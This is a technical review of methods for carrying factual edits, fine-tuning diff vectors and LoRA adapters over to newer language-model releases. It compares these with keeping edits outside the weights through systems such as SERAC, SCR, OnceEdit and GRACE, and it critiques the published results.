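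Lin and colleagues mostly compare the patched Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.1 Instruct, which is better at mathematics. Llama 3.0 Instruct is the more useful comparison for somebody who wants to keep old behaviour. The patched model is within 1.3 points of it on every test in the table except IFEval, where the patched model scores higher. Instruction tuning had lowered Llama 3.0's MMLU score by 1.8 points, and this side effect carried over too, with $\tau_{3.0}$ lowering Llama 3.1's score by 1.7.

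This was probably an easy case, though. The two base models score within 2 points of each other on all these tests, so the update between them may have been small.

The same method also worked for Turkish. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish version of MMLU from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the resulting diff vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised that model's score from 27.7% to 43.2%. The method did not help with Sinhala. Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0%, higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 (29.0%), and adding the diff vector from that fine-tuning lowered its score to 32.3%. Carrying over old knowledge edits could similarly make a new release worse if it already contains more recent information.

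### Where the transfer failed

To find out when transfer breaks down, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints (saved copies) from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the long first stage, which used general web text. The other two came from a short second stage that used better web text and more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same mathematics examples and added the resulting diff vectors to the other checkpoints. These are some of the GSM8K scores:

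| Source of the diff vector | Added to the end of stage 1 | Added to the end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Stage 1, 929,000 steps (end) | 60.4% (its own) | 70.3% |
| Stage 2, 6,000 steps | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| Stage 2, 12,000 steps (end) | 24.0% | 75.5% (its own) |

Applying a diff vector from early in stage 1 cut the final model's score by more than two thirds. A diff vector from 6,000 steps before the final model worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final model directly.

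The number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide to whether a transfer will work. A diff vector moved from the 600,000-step checkpoint to the end of stage 1 produced 43% of the gain from direct fine-tuning. One moved from the end of stage 1 to the first stage-2 checkpoint produced 37%, although only 6,000 steps separate the two. A change of training data can apparently matter as much as hundreds of thousands of steps on the same kind of text.

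Lin and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred diff vector. Their experiment can't really show this, because the two strongest checkpoints are also the two closest together in training.

### Why closely related releases allow it

Lin and colleagues attribute the successes to linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if every model on the straight line between their weights also works well. The hidden units of such models still correspond, and a change that helps one model is likely to help the other.

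For a knowledge edit, the algebra is simple. Let $D$ be the change that the developer's further training made to a matrix $W_0$. Adding the old edit to the new release gives

$$(W_0 + D) + \Delta = (W_0 + \Delta) + D.$$

The right-hand side is the matrix an owner gets by editing first and training afterwards, as in the fine-tuning experiments. The two cases differ only in how $D$ was produced. An edit can affect training that starts from the edited model, whereas the developer trained without the edit. This difference should be small if the training text is unrelated to the edited facts.

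The survival rates that Cheng and colleagues measured, which ranged from nearly all of an edit's gain to none of it, are therefore a rough forecast for transferred edits too. The forecast is probably optimistic, since a new release usually involves much more training than a fine-tuning run on commonsense questions. One could test the argument with little compute by fine-tuning an unedited GPT-J, adding an old MEMIT weight change, and comparing the result with a copy that was edited before fine-tuning.

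### LoRA adapters on simulated and real updates

People who customise models often store their changes in an adapter, a set of LoRA matrices that they can detach from one model and attach to another of the same shape. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) report the most optimistic results in *PortLLM*. They trained adapters for seven tasks on Mistral 7B, simulated a new release by training the base model further on a set of instructions, and attached the old adapters unchanged. Six of the seven scored within about 1 point of retrained adapters, and the seventh, for GSM8K, scored higher.

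Their explanation for this is weak. Khan and colleagues argue that the difference between the old adapter and a retrained one is negligible because the model's weights are, on average, 136 times as large by one measure. But any adapter is tiny compared with the model. By the same reasoning, leaving the adapter out would be negligible, yet without it the updated model scored 15% on GSM8K instead of 41%. They should have compared the difference with the adapter itself.

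A simulated update may also change a model much less than a real one does. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) moved adapters from Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B and from InternLM2 7B to InternLM2.5 7B. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) moved them from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the updates in the Qwen table above. The *Heirloom* adapters had learned how 19 individual users tag films.

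| Update | Task | Old model, old adapter | New model, old adapter | New model, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (simulated) | WinoGrande | 86.0% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B (simulated) | GSM8K | 34.0% | 41.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Commonsense (eight sets) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | HumanEval (programming) | 62.8% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
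| InternLM2 → InternLM2.5 | GSM8K | 74.4% | 39.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B → 2507 | Film tags | 58.9% | 51.6% | 58.3% |

On the real updates, the old adapters halved the mathematics scores but did not lower the programming scores. The commonsense average combines equally uneven results. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.8% on one set of science questions and fell from 73.1% to 18.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The BoolQ score is far worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Some of these losses may therefore be weak evidence about stored knowledge.

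The film tags come closest to a test of individual facts, because Chen and colleagues checked what happened to each answer. After they copied the adapters, 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Retraining the adapters on the new model also turned 17% of the right answers wrong, so copying itself accounts for perhaps 6 points of the 23. Copying still lowered accuracy for 18 of the 19 users. An adapter trained only on public data scored 44.5% on the new model, so the copied adapters kept about half of the benefit of personalisation.

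An old adapter doesn't always perform worse with each further round of training on the model. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, and finally news. After each stage, the old adapter did worse than on the original model but better than no adapter. It did best after the news stage, possibly because news resembles the original training data.

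#### Adapters designed to survive an update

Gu and colleagues also changed how they train the adapter. Their method, Trans-PEFT, switches off random feed-forward layers, or random hidden units within them, while the adapter trains on the old model. This keeps the adapter from relying on any particular piece of stored knowledge. The adapter scored 84.6% on GSM8K when moved to Qwen2.5 without retraining, which is the strongest result for moving an adapter between real releases. A new adapter scored almost the same, and an ordinary old one scored less than half as much.

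Part of the idea might carry over to editing. While MEMIT searches for a new value, it could switch off some of the later feed-forward layers at random, so that the value doesn't depend on any one of them. This wouldn't help if the subject's key has moved, and it would slow the search. Gu and colleagues did not test knowledge edits, and they consider it infeasible to move adapters between separately pretrained models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

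### Aligning separately trained models

Models trained separately have their hidden units in different orders, as in the earlier swapped-unit example. TransFusion, Rinaldi and colleagues' method, reorders a diff vector before adding it to the new model.

Attention is the difficult part because a transformer divides it into parallel heads, and reordering all the units at once could mix units from different heads and change what the model computes. TransFusion therefore matches whole heads first. It compares them by their singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and stay the same when the units are reordered. Within each matched pair, it then looks for the order of units that makes the two sets of weights most similar. It matches feed-forward units in the same way and keeps the orders consistent wherever a layer's input is added to its output. Finally, it applies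 these reorderings to the diff vector.

The same matching works for any number of diff vectors, which would be convenient for an owner with many edits. It also needs no training data.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested reordering on two versions of CLIP ViT-B/16, a model that links images and text. The versions had the same architecture but different pretraining data. Reordering prevented the losses described earlier, but the gains were small. On satellite images (EuroSAT), accuracy rose from 49.0% to 54.0%. The original fine-tuned model scored above 95%, so the transfer recovered only about a tenth of the benefit of fine-tuning. It recovered a smaller share on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.6%.

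A second test, on CLIP's text encoder, produced gains of 2.5 to 6.5 points, but the starting scores were close to chance. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, for example, rose from 50.7% to 56.7%. None of the tests used a large language model.

TransFusion can't be applied directly when the architecture changes, because a reordering needs both models to have the same number of heads and units. Many upgrades don't meet this condition. According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, down from 36 in Qwen3-4B, and three quarters of its attention layers are of a new type.

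#### Mapping adapters across architectures

Other methods try to bridge such differences. *LoRASuite* (Li et al., 2025) derives a conversion matrix from the weights of the old and new models, then pairs up their layers and attention heads. Li and colleagues report that the converted adapters, after a short round of fine-tuning, beat fully retrained ones on mathematics by 6.6 points for Qwen and 1.4 for MiniCPM, with 78% less computing time. Because of the fine-tuning, these gains don't show how much the conversion itself achieved.

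Chen and colleagues tested this with the film tags and the upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The converted adapter scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. Fine-tuning the converted adapter on up to 100 labelled films raised its score only to 26.2%. They had to write their own version of the conversion because the published code doesn't support these two models. Their version produced unusually large weight changes, so the original might do better.

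They also tried copying just the adapter matrices that still fitted the new Phi model, including two in the feed-forward part. This changed only 107 of 2,555 answers and raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which supports the earlier guess that a weight change often does very little, good or bad, in a model it wasn't made for. Matching sizes therefore don't guarantee that an edit will work. Qwen3.5-2B's feed-forward matrices are the same size as those of Qwen3-1.7B, so an old edit would load without an error and might do nothing.

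*Cross-LoRA* (2025) goes further and moves adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without training data. It does this by aligning the main directions of the models' weight matrices. An approximate alignment may be enough for a general skill, but a single subject's key could easily lie outside those directions.

### Copying the behaviour instead of the weights

Heirloom got the best results across generations by training a new adapter on the old model's outputs instead of carrying over its weights. The old personalised model tags the user's stored films again, giving a probability for each of 15 tags, and the new model's adapter learns to match those probabilities. This requires neither the correct tags nor similar architectures. Across three upgrades, including Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, average accuracy was between 0.3 points below and 1.9 points above the old model's. On a phone, the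 4B upgrade took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

Lin and colleagues describe an earlier version of this approach, Qin and colleagues' 2023 work on recyclable tuning. Qin's team transferred fine-tuning between successive versions of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, either by starting from the old weights or by training the new model to imitate the old one.

Someone who has edited a model's knowledge usually has less need for a teacher model, because their list of edits already contains the right answers. If they have lost the list but kept the edited model, they could rebuild the list by asking the model about the subjects they remember editing. They would have to compare its answers with the unedited model's to identify the edits.

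### Would a factual edit survive the move?

A diff vector from fine-tuning is spread over the whole network, so a model can lose some of it and still do most tasks reasonably well. An edit is easier to lose because it depends on a single key staying close to its stored value.

Let $k$ be a subject's key in the old release and $k'$ its key in the new one. The old edit adds $\Delta k$ to the layer's output in the old release and $\Delta k'$ in the new one. The share that still points in the intended direction is

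$$\rho = \frac{(\Delta k)\cdot(\Delta k')}{\|\Delta k\|^2}.$$

If the key hasn't moved, $\rho = 1$. The 60-degree rotation in the hand-worked example gives $\rho = 0.5$. An owner can calculate $\rho$ for every edit by running the subjects' names through both models, without editing anything. A value near zero means the edit is practically absent. A high value doesn't guarantee success, because the new release's later layers may respond differently to the same output.

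There are no published values of $\rho$ for real releases, but Gu and colleagues found a discouraging hint. After fine-tuning Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 on mathematics, they saw similar patterns in attention but clear differences in the activations inside the feed-forward layers, which editing methods use as keys. However, the evidence consists of charts of selected units in one layer, which Gu and colleagues describe as typical, and not a measurement of how far any subject's key had moved.

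However, edits are often stronger than they need to be. Most of the edits in Fu and colleagues' merging experiment still worked after being weakened by averaging with the unedited model, so a transferred edit with $\rho$ around 0.5 could well pass a test on its original prompt. Reworded prompts would fail sooner, because their keys overlap much less with the stored key, even in an unchanged model.

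Strengthening the old weight change might help. When Xu and colleagues combined an old adapter with the base model's own update, they got the best accuracy with the adapter at 1.8 to 1.9 times its original strength. For an edit, dividing $\Delta$ by $\rho$ would restore the intended contribution. It would also amplify any effect on other subjects whose new keys overlap with the old one, so the owner would have to monitor the locality score.

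A more promising compromise is to keep the old correction and replace only the key. Reading a new key is much quicker than searching for a new value, though the owner would still need the statistics $C_0$ for the new release. This could work between releases whose later layers process the edited layer's output similarly. That is plausible for Llama 3.0 and 3.1 but doubtful for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

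### An experiment that would settle it

All of this is inference from adapters and diff vectors. A direct test would mean editing facts into one release, moving the weight change to the next and testing the same facts there. (OnceEdit, which the next section covers, avoids the problem by keeping edits outside the main model.)

Such an experiment would be easy to run. It could use three pairs of releases for which the fine-tuning evidence differs: Llama 3.0 and 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and its 2507 update, and Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 7B. For each pair, the experimenter would pick 1,000 true facts that both releases get wrong and edit them into the older one. AlphaEdit would be a better choice than MEMIT, which barely worked on Llama 3.1 in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The newer release would then answer the same questions in five conditions:

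- without any edits
- with the old weight change
- with the old weight change scaled up
- with the old corrections and new keys
- with new edits made from scratch

The model should write its own answers, and the test should include rewordings and neighbouring facts. If $B$ is the new release's score without edits, the share of the benefit that carried over is

$$\frac{E_{\text{transferred}} - B}{E_{\text{new edits}} - B}.$$

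Comparing this with $\rho$ for each fact would show whether owners can predict which edits will fail. By the earlier estimates, the three pairs would take about 70 GPU-hours, or around $140. The old weight change will probably do well on the Llama pair and badly on Qwen2.5, but this guess is based on much larger weight changes.

Until somebody runs that test, an owner whose new release has the same architecture can try the old weight change on a copy of that release. In the cost formula, an edit that still works counts the same as a fact the new model already knows, so the saving on a short list is small unless every edit works.

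## Keeping edits outside the model's weights

An owner can leave the large model's weights unchanged and store the edits somewhere that a new release doesn't replace, such as a list of sentences or a small second model. The edits then don't have to be transferred to each new release, but the system has to find the right edit for each question, and the model's answer has to follow it.

### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

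SERAC, the 2022 method that keeps edits as a list of text, is an early design of this kind. Each stored edit $z_i$ is a line such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For a question $x$, a classifier $g$ estimates the probability that each edit applies and picks the edit $z^*$ with the highest one. The system then answers with

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

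where $f$ is the original model and $h$ is a small second model that reads the edit together with the question. Mitchell and colleagues trained $g$ and $h$ on example edits, each paired with questions it should affect and questions it should not. Neither part uses the original model's weights or gradients.

In one test, SERAC stored ten zsRE edits at a time for T5-large, a model with 770 million weights. It gave the new answer to 98.6% of the questions the edits should affect and changed fewer than 1% of the other answers. A harder test added questions that follow from an edit, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", and unrelated questions worded much like an edit. On this test, SERAC's success rate was 91.3% and MEND's was 47.8%.

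Mitchell and colleagues tested the same classifier without the second model, $h$, and had the original model read the edit itself. Success fell to 48.7% on the ordinary test and 27.8% on the harder one. T5 often ignored the text it was given. Later models are much better at using such text, so newer designs can do without $h$.

#### Reuse with other base models

Mitchell and colleagues write that an owner can train SERAC once and use it with models of different architectures. They tested this only with T5 models of different sizes, on the two question-answering tasks. Edit success stayed above 99% on the ordinary task and 92% on the harder one.

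The tests covered a narrow range of models, but the result would probably hold for others, because the original model plays no part in the answer when the classifier selects an edit. Edit success therefore depends almost entirely on $g$ and $h$. A bigger problem is the quality of the answers, since $h$ was T5-small in these tests, and a model that small can't write much more than a short answer such as a prime minister's name. Users of a modern chat model would notice the drop in quality whenever a question involved an edited fact, and an owner who wanted better answers would have to train a larger second model.

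Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. It recognised 85.5% of the harder questions that an edit should affect, while the second model answered 98.7% of them correctly when given the edit. A slower classifier that reads the question and the edit together raised overall success from 92.1% to 98.3%. In a fact-checking task, even this version wrongly matched 29% of closely related claims to an edit, from which they might differ by a single number.

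The system needed little extra time or memory to run. The fast classifier added 5 milliseconds to an 87-millisecond answer, and the whole system used about half a gigabyte of extra memory. Each edit took up about 3 kilobytes.

### Giving the model the edited fact as text

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, proposed selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which needs no training at all. Suppose the store contains the false fact that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, one of their test edits. SCR handles a question in three steps:

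1. A retriever, a small model that compares texts by meaning, picks the stored sentences closest to the question.
2. The language model reads these candidates and returns the one that bears on the question, or reports that none does.
3. If it chose a fact, the model answers with that fact in the prompt. Otherwise it answers from its own knowledge.

The second step is needed because similarity alone doesn't reliably show whether an edit applies to a question. A question about DiCaprio's mother is nearly as similar to the stored sentence as one about his citizenship, but the edit should affect only the answer about citizenship.

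#### The comparison with ten editing methods

He and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They made 839 edits from a set of false Wikidata facts and 1,301 from zsRE, one after another, and tested the models after the last edit. The models answered in free text, and an answer counted as correct if the right answer appeared in the first 30 tokens. The table shows scores, in percent, for SCR and some of the stronger editing methods. "Implications" covers questions such as which currency DiCaprio's country uses.

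| Model and facts | Method | Original question | Reworded | Other facts kept | Implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wikidata | SCR | 52.3 | 53.3 | 93.9 | 25.7 |
| | GRACE | 91.9 | 0.4 | 98.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1, Wikidata | SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1, zsRE | SCR | 78.9 | 66.6 | 98.7 | 41.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 77.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 13.7 |
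| Mistral, Wikidata | SCR | 88.6 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 37.3 |
| | WISE | 32.8 | 30.8 | 25.9 | 11.2 |

SCR had the highest average across the four measures in all six combinations of model and dataset, scoring between 56 and 79. An unedited model averages about 27 because it keeps all its other facts.

The comparison is unfair to some of the editing methods. MEMIT scored zero on every measure, but it had to make hundreds of edits one at a time, whereas an owner re-editing a new model can insert them all in one batch. AlphaEdit also scored zero on Llama 2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama 3. Cheng and colleagues got 93% efficacy from AlphaEdit with 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, so this zero mostly reflects poor setup.

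Where AlphaEdit had suitable settings, it nearly matched SCR on the original and reworded zsRE questions. SCR's clear advantages there were in protecting other facts and in working out implications. Even so, it got fewer than half of the implications right. (One published example gives "USA" as the correct citizenship of "Di Caprio" after the edit to Syria. If the dataset contains the same mistake, some of these scores are too low.)

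The Llama 2 result matters most for portability, because it shows that the share of edits that work depends on the model even when the text store is carried over unchanged. On the Wikidata facts, SCR with Llama 2 answered only 52% of the original questions correctly, although the store held a sentence that closely matched each one. With the same store, retriever and prompts, Llama 3.1 reached 92%. Llama 2 must often have rejected the right fact in the second step or failed to use it in the third, but the published results don't separate the two. On zsRE, Llama 2 did slightly better than Llama 3.1.

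### OnceEdit: an edited small model alongside a large one

OnceEdit, from *One for All* (2025), stores the edits in the weights of a small model and combines its output with a large model's, token by token. OnceEdit's developers used TinyLlama as the small model and fine-tuned all 1.1 billion of its weights on the new facts. This damages much of TinyLlama's earlier knowledge, so the system needs a way to determine when to rely on it.

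That is the purpose of the weight token, a special token added to TinyLlama's vocabulary. After TinyLlama reads a question, the score it gives this token is converted by a sigmoid function into a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes $\alpha$ towards 1 for questions about the edits and towards 0 for a set of unrelated questions. At each step of an answer, OnceEdit then computes

$$\bar p = \alpha\, p_s R_s + (1-\alpha)\, p_l R_l,$$

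where $p_s$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the small and large models assign to each possible next token.

#### Mapping between vocabularies

OnceEdit needs the matrices $R_s$ and $R_l$ because the two models have different vocabularies, so their lists of probabilities don't line up. It uses the tokens that both vocabularies share as anchors. Each row of $R_l$ describes one of the large model's tokens by its similarity to every anchor, calculated from the model's vectors for those tokens. This lets OnceEdit describe a token that only one model has through similar tokens that both have.

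The mixture $\bar p$ has one value per anchor, but the large model needs one probability per token in its own vocabulary. OnceEdit therefore uses gradient descent to search for probabilities $p$ that bring $pR_l$ close to $\bar p$. The mapping and the search come from DeePEn, an earlier method for combining models that mostly agree.

An edited model and an unedited one give different answers to questions about the edited facts, so OnceEdit makes two changes to DeePEn's search. DeePEn starts from the large model's own probabilities, which pulls the result towards the old answer, while OnceEdit starts from zeros. OnceEdit also replaces $\bar p$ with a target that puts all the probability on the top entry.

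Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 for a question about Michael Jordan's sport. TinyLlama gives "baseball" 90% and "basketball" 5%, and the large model gives them 2% and 90%. If both words are anchors and the mapping leaves them unchanged, the mixture gives "baseball" 54.8% and "basketball" 39%. OnceEdit then sets the search's target to 100% "baseball", so a search that stops early is less likely to return to "basketball".

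Both ideas were necessary. With plain DeePEn, Llama 2 kept only 2% of its answers to unrelated zsRE questions, and adding the weight token raised this to 99%. The changes to the search raised the edit success rate in GPT-J from 20% to 84%. Plain DeePEn may have done so badly on GPT-J because the model shares only 17,830 of its 50,400 tokens with TinyLlama.

#### Scores on older and newer models

The main test used 1,000 edits from each dataset on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-J. The score averages success on the original questions, success on reworded ones and the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same. On zsRE, OnceEdit scored 0.92, ahead of WISE at 0.82 and MEMIT at 0.78. On CounterFact, it scored 0.72, ahead of DEFER, a reimplementation of SERAC, at 0.66. The 0.72 appears to be a mistake, because OnceEdit's scores on the three models, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.74, average 0.77.

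These figures come from the lenient test, which gives the models the correct earlier tokens of each answer. When the models wrote their own answers, OnceEdit still scored 0.91 on zsRE but 0.68 on CounterFact.

Its developers also tried 200 edits on four newer or larger models, again with the models writing their own answers:

| Model | zsRE: edits that worked | zsRE: unrelated answers kept | CounterFact: edits that worked | CounterFact: unrelated answers kept |
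|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 97% | 99% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 74% | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 91% | 79% | 18% |

The last column shows that on CounterFact, each model changed at least three quarters of the answers that the edits should have left alone. *One for All* attributes this low locality to the nature of CounterFact's prompts but doesn't explain why the newer models did worse than the older ones.

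In another of its experiments, the developers left the weight token untrained. Almost no edits worked, but Llama 2 and Mistral kept 96% to 99% of their unrelated CounterFact answers, so combining the models does little harm in itself. The trained token must be giving TinyLlama control of too many questions, perhaps because CounterFact's test prompts are worded so much like its edits.

Better settings might recover some of the loss. With 200 edits to Llama 2, training the token at half the usual strength raised the share of unrelated answers kept from 53% to 76%, though success on reworded questions fell from 89% to 70%. Settings can't fully explain the loss in the newer models, because the weight $\alpha$ comes from TinyLlama alone, and a given copy of TinyLlama would produce the same $\alpha$ for a question whichever large model it worked with.

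The 70B result is also disappointing, because large models take the most compute to edit directly. A larger model may be more confident in its old answers, which would then outweigh TinyLlama's whenever $\alpha$ is moderate. Recording $\alpha$ for the failed edits would test this.

#### Editing time and the cost of attaching a model

OnceEdit saves time from the second model onward. For a single model, fine-tuning one layer or using GRACE took about 0.7 times as long as OnceEdit. For all three models, fine-tuning took 2.1 times as long as OnceEdit, GRACE 2.2 times, WISE 3.9 times and ROME 8.2 times. MEMIT took more than 100 times as long, but its time includes computing statistics on ordinary text, and Gupta and colleagues showed that most of this computation is avoidable.

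Attaching another large model requires new mapping matrices. Computing them is equivalent to processing 973 tokens with Llama 2, 683 with Mistral or 886 with GPT-J, which takes a modern GPU about a second at most. The computation increases with vocabulary size. Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, would need the equivalent of processing at most 2,400 tokens by the formula in *One for All*, which is still trivial compared with hours of re-editing.

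The overhead of running the method is less clear, because the developers acknowledge it but report no answer times. TinyLlama also has to process every token, which adds about 16% to the computation for Llama 2, and the search runs again for each token of the answer. Memory could also be a problem. The two mapping matrices for Llama 2 have about a billion entries each, so together they take up 4 gigabytes if stored in full at 16 bits. For Llama 3 8B, the larger matrix alone could take up 8 gigabytes.

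OnceEdit's biggest gap is the lack of any comparison with edits supplied as text, which are just as portable and much simpler. It also needs the large model's token vectors and full list of probabilities, so it can't be used with most closed models.

The edits are still weight changes, but they survive a new release of the large model because they are in TinyLlama, which stays the same. Replacing TinyLlama or adding facts later requires more training, and the developers tested only edits made in one batch.

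### Memories that belong to one model

An external memory can't always be moved to another model. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged but stores edits as the model's internal vectors. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that enters a chosen layer when the model processes the question whose answer is being edited. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, found by 100 steps of gradient descent through the rest of the model. When a new question produces a vector within the radius of a stored key, the layer returns the stored value.

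Hartvigsen and colleagues call GRACE model-agnostic, and an owner can add a GRACE memory to any common transformer. But the keys and values in that memory come from one particular model, as in a ROME edit, so a replacement model needs a new set. Fine-tuning might also disable entries without warning, because the model gives its unedited answer to any question whose vector drifts outside an entry's radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues didn't test this.

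GRACE has advantages within one model. An owner can inspect or delete individual edits, and a small T5 model with about 4,500 entries took only 1.32 times as long to answer. But GRACE handles reworded questions poorly (0.4% in the table above). He and colleagues found that these questions usually fell outside the radius, and that widening it helped very little.

Learned prompts have the same limitation. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a method that converts each edit into soft prompt tokens, which are trained vectors placed before the question. *Don't Start Over* (2026) finds that soft prompts storing users' preferences become incompatible when the model changes, and it trains a small network to translate the old vectors for the new model. People who maintain factual edits can avoid this step if they keep the original sentences and generate new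 vectors from them.

### What a new model still needs

With a text store, moving to a new model requires testing but no editing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a move at Verint, a company whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service retrieves source texts and has a language model answer from them. Verint has to replace the models behind its products about once a year, when the hosting companies withdraw them.

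The old model was Claude 3 Haiku, and 11 models were candidates to replace it. Two of them, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needs. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. With essentially the same prompt and the same sources, the candidates' estimated share of correct answers on Verint's own questions ranged from 9 points below the old model's (Nova Micro) to 13 points above it (Claude 4.5 Haiku).

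The prompt needed less work than expected. For one of the chosen models, Casey and colleagues rewrote it by hand and with two automatic tools, and none of the new versions was clearly better than the original.

Evidence on heavily tuned prompts is more mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts optimised for one model to others, across 11 models, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moved prompts helped in 31 of 49 model pairs and hurt in 16. Neither experiment involved edited facts. These results, like SCR's on Llama 2, suggest that an owner should start with a plain prompt and test it on every new model.

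OnceEdit needs the same tests plus new mapping matrices. SERAC needs the least work, because the original model doesn't answer the edited questions.

### Costs that recur with every question

#### Slower answers

Re-editing takes computing time once per release, while an external memory takes some for every question. SCR's second step calls the language model an extra time, but He and colleagues give answer times only for the ten editing methods. By the earlier estimate, re-editing 1,000 facts takes 8.2 GPU-hours if the new model already gets half of them right. If SCR's extra call uses one second of GPU time, these calls would use as much GPU time as re-editing after about 30,000 questions.

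A hobbyist could take years to reach that point, but a service the size of Verint's would reach it within hours. At one second per chat, the extra step would take such a service almost 1,500 GPU-hours a month. Servers that process many questions together would need much less time for each one, and a small classifier like SERAC's would reduce it further. Still, changing the weights takes less computing when a model answers very many questions between releases.

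Search also adds a delay. *Stream2LLM* (2026) reports that fetching outside text can take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. That range covers web searches and very large databases, but searching a few thousand edits should be much faster.

#### Missed edits

An edit that the retriever doesn't find has no effect. WikiBigEdit showed that this problem gets worse as the store of edits grows and when a question doesn't name the edited subject. He et al. found that the choice of retriever changed success on the original zsRE questions by about 5 points, and that retrieving more sentences brought in more irrelevant ones. They recommend retrieving three to five.

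Model owners with a short list of edits could put the whole list in every prompt instead of searching it for relevant ones. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) notes that the amount of text a model can read limits this approach. But 1,000 facts of 15 tokens each total 15,000 tokens, which many current models can accept. The drawbacks are the extra computation for each prompt and the risk that the model picks out the wrong fact.

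#### Conflict with what the model has learned

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an edit supplied in the prompt has to override what the model knows, whereas ordinary retrieval adds to it. Current models usually follow the prompt when the two conflict. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

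Compliance fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Well-known facts were harder to override in this situation. Llama 4 Maverick followed the statement for 85% of obscure subjects but only 54% of famous ones. An edit that contradicts common knowledge, such as a hospital's own maximum dose, is therefore most likely to be ignored in a long conversation.

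How often a model follows a document depends heavily on its instructions. Models followed the document almost every time when Jeripity Venkata told them to rely only on it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when he told them to use their own knowledge. SCR prompts the model to answer from the updated fact, which should help.

The store can also hold contradictory entries. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) finds that a model often repeats an outdated fact from old text even when the correction is in the same prompt. If a minister resigns, the owner should delete the old entry as well as add the new one. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) similarly criticizes SERAC, GRACE and WISE for accumulating edits without retiring stale ones.

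### Reasons to change the weights anyway

Researchers who edit weights often treat retrieval as a separate subject. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) excludes it because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and lists its drawbacks as dependence on the retriever, limits on prompt length, delay and added complexity. Excluding retrieval because the parameters stay the same is only a matter of definition, and someone who needs correct answers has no reason to care where the correction is stored. Most of the practical drawbacks are modest for a list of a thousand facts.

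Better reasons for editing the weights come from how people distribute and use models. A developer who publishes weights can't make everyone who downloads them run a retriever and a list of corrections. A correction in the weights reaches everyone who uses that file, and models derived from it at least start out with the correction. Some devices also lack the memory for a second model or a longer prompt.

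Deletions are the clearest case where edits can't be kept outside the weights. Telling a model not to reveal a home address leaves the address in its weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the instruction. The store of edits may even make matters worse, since it has to identify the person whose details the owner wants to hide. Changing the weights is the only option, though an edit may suppress the address without removing it.

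The need to reason about edited facts is a weaker argument for changing the weights. Retrieval works poorly on questions that combine several facts, but models using SCR still inferred far more of the implications of edited facts than models edited with AlphaEdit did.

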